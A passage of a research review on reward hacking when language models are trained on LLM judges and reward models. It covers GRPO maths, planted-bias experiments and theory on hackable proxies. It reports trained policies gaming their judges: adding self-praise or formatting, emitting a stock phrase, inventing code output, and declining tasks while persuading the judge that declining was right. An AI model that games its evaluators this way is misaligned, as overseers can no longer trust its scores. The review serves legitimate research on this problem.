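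GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, *σ*, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by *J*/*σ*. Rad and colleagues derive this result and conclude that the policy improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero, and learns to be wrong if it is negative. Their experiments with a programming task were broadly consistent with this. In their analysis, a smaller positive *J* slows training but doesn't change where it ends.

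That last conclusion holds only without a KL penalty. With one, the formula for the best policy implies that training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(*J*/*β*). If a policy starts by being right half the time and *β* is 0.2, its accuracy ends at 99.3% with a perfect checker, 98.6% with a *J* of 0.85, and 82% with a *J* of 0.3. So random errors lower the final accuracy, as Gupta and Joshi also note, but accuracy never falls below its starting level as long as *J* is positive.

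As shown earlier, a ranking is correct if *J* is positive and the error rates are the same for every system. For training, the error rate must instead be the same for every kind of right answer the policy can produce, and likewise for every kind of wrong answer.

Two checkers with identical error rates can therefore have very different effects. Suppose again that the policy is right half the time and makes the claim in 30% of its answers, equally often in right and wrong ones. One checker accepts 93% of right answers and 33.5% of wrong ones at random. The other accepts every answer that contains the claim. Among the rest, it accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so its overall rates are also 93% and 33.5%.

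| | Errors at random | Claim always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's *J* before training | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Accuracy before training | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after training, *β* = 0.2 | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy after training, *β* = 0.1 | 99.7% | 65% |

On a leaderboard of systems that all behave this way but differ in accuracy, the two checkers would give the same pass rates and the same correct ranking. In training, the second checker scores a wrong answer with the claim higher than a right answer without it. Weakening the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the policy less accurate, because the policy puts more probability on answers with the claim, and only half of those are right.

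Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call the first kind of error random and the second systematic. They find that *J* doesn't predict how systematic errors affect training, and instead use two measurements taken before training. One is how often the policy's answers contain the trigger, the feature that makes the checker accept an answer. The other, which they call conditional advantage, is the average advantage that answers with the trigger would get from a perfect checker. The product of the two is the covariance between the trigger and the true advantage, which is the Cov(*f*, *q*) term on a different scale. In their experiments, frequent triggers tended to halt progress if the covariance was positive and to ruin the policy if it was negative.

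### When a bias does not steer training

A bias has no effect if the feature it rewards never appears in the answers sampled during training. Rad and colleagues show that this kind of training can't create answers that initially had zero probability, because it only makes existing answers more or less likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that their policy never exploited two of the eight biases they planted because the features those biases reward were rare.

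If the claim is rare, appearing in one answer in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight won't include it. But a program that uses 100 prompts per step draws 800 answers, so the claim turns up a little less than once a step on average. A lone answer with the claim among seven equally good ones gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each answer when two contain it. The KL penalty matters more for rare features, because making one common incurs a large penalty. With *b* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, a feature that starts in 1% of answers would reach 60%, one that starts in 0.1% would reach 13%, and one that starts in 0.001% would reach only about 0.15%.

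Errors that depend on the prompt rather than the answer don't steer training either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that wrongly pass some incorrect programs, with the errors tied to particular tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper found that these errors raised the reward in training but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

A feature also fails to spread if it lowers an answer's quality by more than the bonus raises its score. If the two answers in the group of eight that contain the claim deserved 4.5 instead of 6, the judge would give them 5.5. Their advantages would be −1.73, and training would make the claim less common.

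This protection lasts only if the claim itself makes answers worse, not if it just happens to be more common in bad answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers deserve a 6 and half a 4, and it makes the claim in 10% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Answers with the claim are then 1.6 points worse on average, so a 1-point bonus isn't enough and the claim declines at first. But the few good answers that contain it get a 7, the highest score. In the idealised training with a step size of 0.1, the claim's prevalence falls from 50% to about 40% in the first ten steps, is almost back to 50% after twenty, and reaches 94% after fifty. In general, as Shapira and colleagues explain, a small number of answers with very high rewards can outweigh the averages as training pressure grows, and reverse the direction of the change. A check early in training could therefore give the wrong impression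 of where the bias will lead.

Finally, a strong enough KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that, for a pass/fail checker, the remaining change is proportional to 1/*β*. At *β* = 5, system A would make the claim in 34% of its answers instead of 98%, but the 0.45-point quality gain from the earlier example would shrink to about 0.02 points.

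## Experiments that train on a biased judge

The formulas in the previous section describe an idealised policy. Checking them on real language models is hard because researchers rarely know exactly which biases a judge has or how good the policy's answers are. Some researchers have planted a bias of known size in a judge and trained a model on its scores. Others have trained on ordinary judges and used an answer key or a stronger judge to check whether the policy was really improving.

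### A planted bonus

Wang and colleagues' judges, which add a planted 0.5-point bonus, are part of a test bed called CHERRL. The policy trains on the total, but the program also records the clean score (the rubric score from 0 to 1, without the bonus), so the researchers can see at every step how much of the reward comes from the bonus. The judge and the feature checker both run on Qwen3.5-27B. The policy is the much smaller Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

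The researchers planted four biases, one per run: a bonus for particular words, a fixed format, a friendly tone or self-praise. They tried each bias on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical conversations), for a total of eight runs. The policy exploited the bias in six of them.

The table compares those six runs with training on the clean score alone. The onset is the step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The in-domain test is IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others. Arena-Hard is a general test in which a different language model compares pairs of answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench, 42.8 on HealthBench and 10.3 on Arena-Hard.

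| Training prompts | Planted bias | Onset (step) | In-domain test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
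| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Every exploited bias lowered the policy's score on the in-domain test by 3 to 11 points compared with clean training. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both sets of prompts. On HealthBench, it lowered the score from 47.4 to 36.1, well below the model's score before training.

Arena-Hard scores mostly didn't show this. In four of the six runs, the score was about the same as after clean training, or higher. The VerInstruct model that learned to praise itself was the worst of its group at following instructions but had the best Arena-Hard score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores for some of the same habits that the planted bonuses rewarded. They didn't test this, and a difference of one or two points on scores around 10 could partly be noise. A third test, WritingBench, showed a drop in all six runs,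 though in two of them it was only from 4.1 to 4.0.

In the two remaining runs, the judge rewarded a friendly tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench. The total and clean scores stayed close together throughout both runs, probably because the policy rarely produced these features to begin with. On HealthBench, however, where it is natural to end a response with reassurance, the friendly tone spread faster than any other bias. The bonus for a friendly tone was the same size on VerInstruct and HealthBench, so one can't tell from the judge alone whether a bias will steer training.

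The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how strongly each feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They measure this by dividing the odds of seeing the feature in successful answers by the odds of seeing it in failed ones. The ratio was about 1 for the friendly tone on HealthBench and for particular words on VerInstruct, which both spread early. For self-praise, it was 0.53 on VerInstruct and 0.57 on HealthBench, so self-praise was at first more common in failed answers. That would slow its spread, as the small-step formula predicts, and may also explain why it did so much harm once it took over. But this pattern rests on only six runs, and the ratio doesn't account for a feature's initial rarity, which would also delay its spread.

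The size of the bonus had less effect than one might expect. For particular words on HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 moved the onset from step 133 to step 91, and raising it to 1.0 moved the onset only to step 70. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the effect of the bonus's size and could explain some of this. For the fixed format on VerInstruct, the feature reached 30% of high-scoring answers at about step 311 regardless of the bonus. That format seems to be hard for the policy to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

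Exploitation was also hard to spot in individual answers. Wang and colleagues had a language model look for it in samples of the policy's reasoning and answers, one training step at a time, and the model flagged nothing in three of the six runs. Showing it the judge's total score didn't help. An automated agent that could compare early and late answers detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of when it began fell inside the researchers' range or within six steps of it.

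The clean score also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps, and their grades differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. A planted bias is also simpler than the biases of an ordinary judge, which overlap and depend on the subject. So CHERRL is good evidence that a bonus can take over training in the way the formulas describe, but not of how often this happens with ordinary judges.

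### Error rates and triggers

Researchers can more easily see which errors matter in mathematics and programming tasks, because they know the right answers. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that training outcomes depend less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to produce the answers the checker misjudges.

| Fault in the checker | Test | Accuracy after training on a correct checker | Accuracy after training on the faulty one |
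|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses its verdicts on 40% of questions | MATH-500 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite opening | Arithmetic | 85.6% | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming term | Arithmetic | 85.6% | 0.6% |

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a program that reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, rewarding wrong answers and giving right ones nothing. The policy still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%. Nothing in a question shows whether its verdicts are reversed, so the policy can't learn to be wrong on just those questions. Habits that lead to right answers earn rewards on 60% of questions and miss them on the other 40%. This gives a Youden's *J* of 0.2, so training weakly favors those habits. When Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on half the questions, *J* was zero and the policy learned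 nothing.

Random errors can do more damage than this. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with verdicts reversed on only 30% of questions, though *J* was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers to programming tasks lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The formulas predict the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

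The two arithmetic results come from Egashira and colleagues, who trained small models to add and subtract decimals. Their checker was correct except that it also accepted any answer containing one chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy put it at the start of its answers and mostly still did the arithmetic properly. But with nearly every answer accepted, right and wrong answers earned the same reward, so the policy stopped improving. When the word was a programming term, it did much more harm, because the policy began to write computer code instead of working through the arithmetic, and then made up the code's output.

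Training could collapse completely even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues also compared checkers that accept near misses. One that was lenient on both sides of the true value only halted progress, but one that was lenient on a single side could make training collapse, even though its error rate was lower. Presumably the one-sided checker is more likely to accept answers aimed slightly to its lenient side than answers aimed at the true value.

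A policy can also learn to avoid judge errors that count against it. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected correct answers written in English, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the policy switched to Chinese. The checker's error rate was very high at first but fell as the policy changed language.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is the most careful of these experiments because it fixed its main predictions before collecting data and repeated each training run with five random seeds. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks in two ways. One version rewarded programs for passing the three or so tests that came with each task, and the other rewarded them for passing about a hundred newer tests instead. The original tests let through many programs that failed the newer ones, which raised the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the two versions ended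 only 0.2 points apart, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points.

These errors aren't random, since the same wrong program passes every time. But a wrong program that passes one task's tests won't help on another task, so the model has no general strategy to learn. The share of wrongly accepted programs was already at its long-run level in the first few steps. The 8.4 points also overstate the fault in the original tests. A review of all 2,821 wrongly accepted programs found that only about 48% were clearly wrong and the rest had failed the newer tests for other reasons. The result held in two other small models, but the tasks were short and training lasted only 400 steps, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

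A trigger can ruin a training run even if nobody planted it. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with an ordinary language-model judge that tended to accept a stock phrase with no answer after it. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of that phrase. Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Li, Wu and Liu trained the same model with the same judge ten times, changing only the random seed, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

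*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict such failures before training begins by measuring how often a judge accepts certain worthless answers and how often the policy would give them. The acceptance rates vary widely even between related judges. One Qwen judge accepted a particular worthless answer on about 85% of problems, while a newer Qwen judge with the same instructions accepted each worthless answer on at most 1.5% of problems.

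### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit when it reasons at length before giving a score. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge, whose scores defined what counted as a good answer. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9 on about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

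For every policy trained on a judge that scored straight away, the training judge's scores kept rising, usually to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Penalties of this kind did work in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where a 1.5-billion-parameter judge graded school mathematics, so their effectiveness seems to depend on the setting.

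The gold judge rated policies higher when they were trained with judges that reasoned first. The table compares this outcome with how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers before policy training, where 100 is perfect agreement. "Copied reasoning" means the judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did its policies end with high gold scores? |
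|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, not copied | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, not copied | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement on fixed answers predicted training results poorly. Policies trained on the judge with the highest agreement failed by the gold standard, while policies trained on a judge less than a third of its size, with almost four points less agreement, succeeded. The fixed answers came from a range of other models, but a policy in training soon writes answers unlike any of them, and the judge's mistakes on these new answers are the ones that affect what the policy learns.

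The successful policies were not good either. The researchers read about 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge. It consistently declined to do the task and added text to persuade the judge that declining was right. The judging instructions already included rules against such tactics, and changing the instructions further didn't help. Training on better judges had thus led the policy to exploit a flaw that those judges shared with the gold judge.

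A judge from another family had the same flaw. Liu and colleagues tested the same policy on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. A policy trained on a judge that compares answers in pairs scored higher in both categories, with 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by manipulating the judge. GPT-4.1 may well rank ordinary models sensibly, but it failed badly once the list included a model that had learned to manipulate judges.

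This weakens any experiment that relies on a stronger judge to measure true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which grades its policies every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. However, the policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not fool GPT-4.1 as successfully as the Llama policies did, and the researchers can only suggest that the starting model makes a difference.

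### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. As a reference, they used three judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

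Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge now considered met but hadn't before, and calculated the share that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose over the course of training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The true shares of wrong credits are probably higher, because a credit didn't count as wrong if even one reference judge accepted it.

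Results on HealthBench, an outside test, were similar. The medical policy trained on the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained on the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

The weak judge mistakenly gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or covered the right topic but not the specific point. Each kind of mistake made up roughly a third of about 53,000 wrong credits. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many. These errors aren't tied to one obvious feature of the text, as a planted bonus for self-praise would be, but a policy can still exploit them by mentioning many relevant things without getting any of them quite right.

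The rubric was incomplete, so using a strong judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference judges to compare the medical policy trained on the strong judge with the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

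About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Adding material was therefore a good way to earn points, and the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The strong judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, but as a measure of a good medical answer, the rubric in effect gave a bonus for length. Language models also gave the verdicts without the rubric, but a typical length bias would have pushed those verdicts towards the trained policy's longer answers, not away from them. The link between the rubric's balance and the longer answers is still only a correlation, since nobody retrained the policy with a rebalanced rubric.

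The study is stronger because the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Evidence on larger policies is scarce. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, few went beyond 32 billion parameters, and 44 used a Qwen model. Many of the main results, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, also come from a single run per setting. A single run may be misleading in either direction, since five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed in the experiment by Li, Wu and Liu.

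### One judge in both roles

Few studies test the same judge both as a ranker and as a source of reward. Wang and colleagues did not use their planted judge to rank a set of systems, and Liu and colleagues measured how well their training judges scored individual answers, but not how well those judges ranked models. The closest thing to a direct comparison came by accident, from a training run that went wrong in *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026). The study trained four small models with four different mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in total.

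In that run, Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. After about 400 steps, GPT-4o's scores rose sharply, even on SimpleQA, a set of questions that the model hadn't trained on. The scores rose because the model had started to use headings, bold type and bulleted lists, not because it knew more. GPT-4o often accepted wrong answers presented this way, a bias that nobody had planted.

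Su measured it by having GPT-4o add similar formatting to several models' answers, without changing the content, and then judge them again. The table shows the results for 150 SimpleQA questions. All four models started from Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Answers containing the correct one | Judged correct | Judged correct after reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| Mixture of rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 16.7% |
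| Mathematics only | – | 3.3% | 14.7% |
| HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 41.3% |

For the first three models, reformatting added 11 to 12 points and left their order unchanged. A common-mode bias has this effect when every system has the feature, but these models were only a few questions apart, so their order is a weak test. The HotpotQA model had learned to get the same bonus during training. GPT-4o scored it 26 points higher than the untrained model, although slightly fewer of its answers contained the correct answer.

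The size of the effect is uncertain. Su's training curves show the model trained on HotpotQA reaching about 95% on SimpleQA, far above the 31.3% in this sample, and Su doesn't explain the difference. Reformatting that model's SimpleQA answers raised its score by another 10 points, so its original answers weren't getting the judge's full bonus for formatting. On HotpotQA, reformatting lowered its score by 4 points but raised the scores of the two other models tested by 7 and 13.

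The other 15 runs showed no such jump. Three of them trained other models on the same HotpotQA reward, and six more used it for part of the training on those models. Exploiting the bias could have added about 11 points in each of these nine runs. Su didn't repeat the runs with new random seeds, so it isn't clear whether Qwen3-4B was unusually prone to exploiting the bias or did so by chance.

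## Why a correct ranking of existing systems does not certify a judge for training

In Su's experiment, extra formatting did not change GPT-4o's ranking of three models, but GPT-4o badly overrated a fourth that had learned to add the formatting itself. Ranking only the first three would not have revealed this. Correctly ranking a fixed list of systems is a much weaker requirement than correctly ranking every policy that training might reach, and this difference can be made mathematically precise.

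### A list of systems and a continuum of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to train on a proxy, a stand-in for the reward one really wants. Here, the proxy is the judge's score and the true reward is target quality. The two are hackable on a set of policies if they rank two of those policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If there is no such pair, they are unhackable. A tie doesn't count as an opposite order.

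One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward is 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can clean any combination of rooms, it has eight possible policies, and the reward never ranks two of them in the wrong order. It only misses some differences, such as the one between cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning nothing.

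Now suppose the robot can decide partly by chance. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, it earns 0.5 points on average and is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 point and is worth 1. The worse policy now gets the higher reward, although only the set of policies has changed.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some proxy leaves out part of the true order without reversing any of it, and still distinguishes some of the policies. They also prove a stricter result for sets that contain an open region, which roughly means a policy together with every policy that differs from it slightly. On such a set, an unhackable proxy, meaning one that reverses none of the true order, must either give all policies the same score or put them in exactly the true order.

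*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite sets. The original required only two policies that behave differently. The corrected version also requires that the policies don't all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action. Suppose policy B answers like A half the time and like C the other half. Under any reward, B's average is halfway between those of A and C, so a proxy must keep the order of the three, reverse it or tie them all, and can't tie just two. Any two policies lie on a line, so the theorem needs at least three. The correction excludes only special cases and leaves the contrast between the two theorems intact.

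A leaderboard contains a finite set of systems. In the running example, neighbouring systems are 0.5 points apart in quality and the bias changes the gaps by at most 0.04, so the judge's score is unhackable on A, B and C. But training moves A through a continuum of slightly different policies, and the quality gaps between them can be arbitrarily small. If a new version of A claims to be complete and correct in 31% of its answers instead of 30%, and is 0.005 points worse in quality, the judge scores it 0.005 points higher.

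The proof is short when policies can be mixed freely. Suppose the judge never reverses two policies. Then some policy is best in both true quality and the judge's score, and another is worst in both. A mixture of the two answers like the best policy a fixed share of the time and like the worst one otherwise. Now suppose another policy is as good as the 60% mixture but gets the same score as the 80% mixture. The 70% mixture is better than this policy but scores lower, which contradicts the assumption that the judge never reverses two policies. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture in both quality and score, so both measures put all policies in the same order.

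This condition is very strict. If a policy can give any answer to each prompt, the score must equal quality times a positive constant, plus an optional offset that depends only on the prompt. A bonus for self-praise violates the condition, and even a judge that always scores better answers higher can violate it. Suppose three answers to a prompt have qualities of 5, 6 and 7, and the judge scores them 5, 6 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 6 in both quality and score. A policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has a lower average quality, 5.8, but a higher average score, 7.

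### What the theorem leaves open

Training on that last judge would still be safe. In the idealised training described earlier, a small step changes average quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and score, which can't be negative if better answers always score higher. The judge ranks some pairs of policies wrongly, but training never moves from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

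*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a different proof of the open-region theorem that makes this easier to see. From any policy, one direction of change raises quality fastest and one raises the score fastest. Unless the two are the same, some third direction raises the score and lowers quality. But training roughly follows the direction that raises the score fastest, which lowers quality only if it is more than 90 degrees from the direction that raises quality fastest. If the judge mostly measures quality, the angle may stay smaller than that for a long time.

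Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that a competent training program would produce. The set of policies whose score is close to the maximum contains an open region, and so does the set of policies that nearly always act in the same way.

The theorem does not strictly cover real language models, though. A model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can reach don't fill an open region in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without an open region, and only some of these allow an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The concern largely remains, because the argument about directions also applies to changes in a model's weights.

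The theorem also doesn't account for the size of a reversal, so a loss of 0.001 points counts as much as a loss of 3. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals above some threshold, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. As it stands, the theorem implies that a correct ranking can't prove a judge safe to train on. Experiments are needed to find out how often a judge that ranks well trains badly.

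### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The most direct experiment is in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training with a reward model made from human preferences.) The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of 8,000 prompts 16 times, and nine reward models scored the answers. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to every prompt with another of the 16, and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

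They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days, together with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes. The trained models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, while the model they all started from scored 1178. Four of the nine scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error. Reward model size was a poor predictor of policy quality, since a reward model with 7 billion parameters produced a better policy (1204) than the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family (1173).

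Separately, Frick and colleagues tested the reward models on 16,038 votes between answers from 20 other systems. They measured how well each reward model ranked the 20 systems and how often it agreed with the voter on a single pair. Ranking quality, measured by Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, barely correlated with the Arena scores of the trained models. Agreement on single pairs predicted those scores best, and the correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by the kinds of prompt it handled worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used test of reward models, correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

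This early result comes from only nine reward models, so an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, so the best one may have come out on top partly by chance. The reward models they chose were all popular and high-scoring, which makes any predictor look weaker than it would across good and bad ones.

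The training was also offline, meaning the reward models scored only answers from the original Llama. They never scored anything the policy wrote after training began, so the policy had little chance to find new ways to raise its score. Frick and colleagues note that methods that keep sampling new answers might require different qualities in a reward model.

Frick and colleagues also measured how well a reward model distinguishes answers from the same model, using 32 answers per prompt to problems with known solutions. This predicted the training outcome less well than agreement on pairs from different systems did. That doesn't fit neatly with the idea that training depends on differences between one policy's answers, which would suggest that the same-model measure should predict best. They point out that correctness and voters' preferences are different targets, and that the final test used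 voters.

### Later tests with more reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a harder benchmark predicts results better. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers then had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers written by a single model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

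Benchmark scores predicted training results less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), which samples new answers during training. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Several of the highest-scoring reward models, which had been built from a different model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts, produced much worse policies. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They report the best checkpoint of each run, not the last, so their results would not show a policy that improved at first and later began to exploit its judge.

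How well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the results of training with it depends heavily on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

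*R-Align* (2026) studied judges that write out their reasons. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of training, while a stricter score that also checks their reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The judges' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%. This narrow range leaves little variation to correlate with training results, but it also means that accuracy would have been little help in choosing between the judges.

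*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a better RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

All these results concern accuracy on individual prompts, so the evidence for a near-zero correlation for system rankings still comes mainly from the nine cases of Frick and colleagues.

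### Judges that separate systems but not answers

A judge can rank systems perfectly and still give useless rewards. In an extreme case, a judge could identify which system wrote an answer and always give that system's average quality as the score: 6.0 for A, 6.5 for B and 7.0 for C. This would rank the three systems correctly, but all of A's answers would get the same score, so A would learn nothing from training on these scores.

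Real judges are less extreme, but some give very similar scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that this makes training slow. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer.

The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models to imitate it and constructed an artificial sixth that put all answers in exactly the true order but gave most of them similar scores. They rescaled all the scores to a common range to make their variances comparable.

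The five imperfect reward models ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but their scores had three to six times the variance of the artificial model's scores. They raised the policy's true reward faster than the artificial model did. For a short time, training on one of them worked better than training on the true reward itself. Across all six reward models, the gain after one pass through the training data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. With only six reward models, one of them built to make the point, these figures illustrate the theory more than they measure how strong the effect usually is.

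The advantage also didn't last. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner, and it could fall as the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors.

Another experiment compared four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies, and the best one differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest gains in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate and these gains didn't carry over to the true reward. So no single ranking of reward models is enough to choose one for a particular policy.

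GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should reduce the problem of low variance but can't break exact ties. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes training that adds a judge's score to a check of whether the answer succeeds. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, only the check determines their order.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reducing ties can matter more than accuracy. The judges graded medical and science answers against lists of criteria, using either true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet the policies trained on them scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker judge, policies trained on ratings scored higher in only three of eight. Many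 of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

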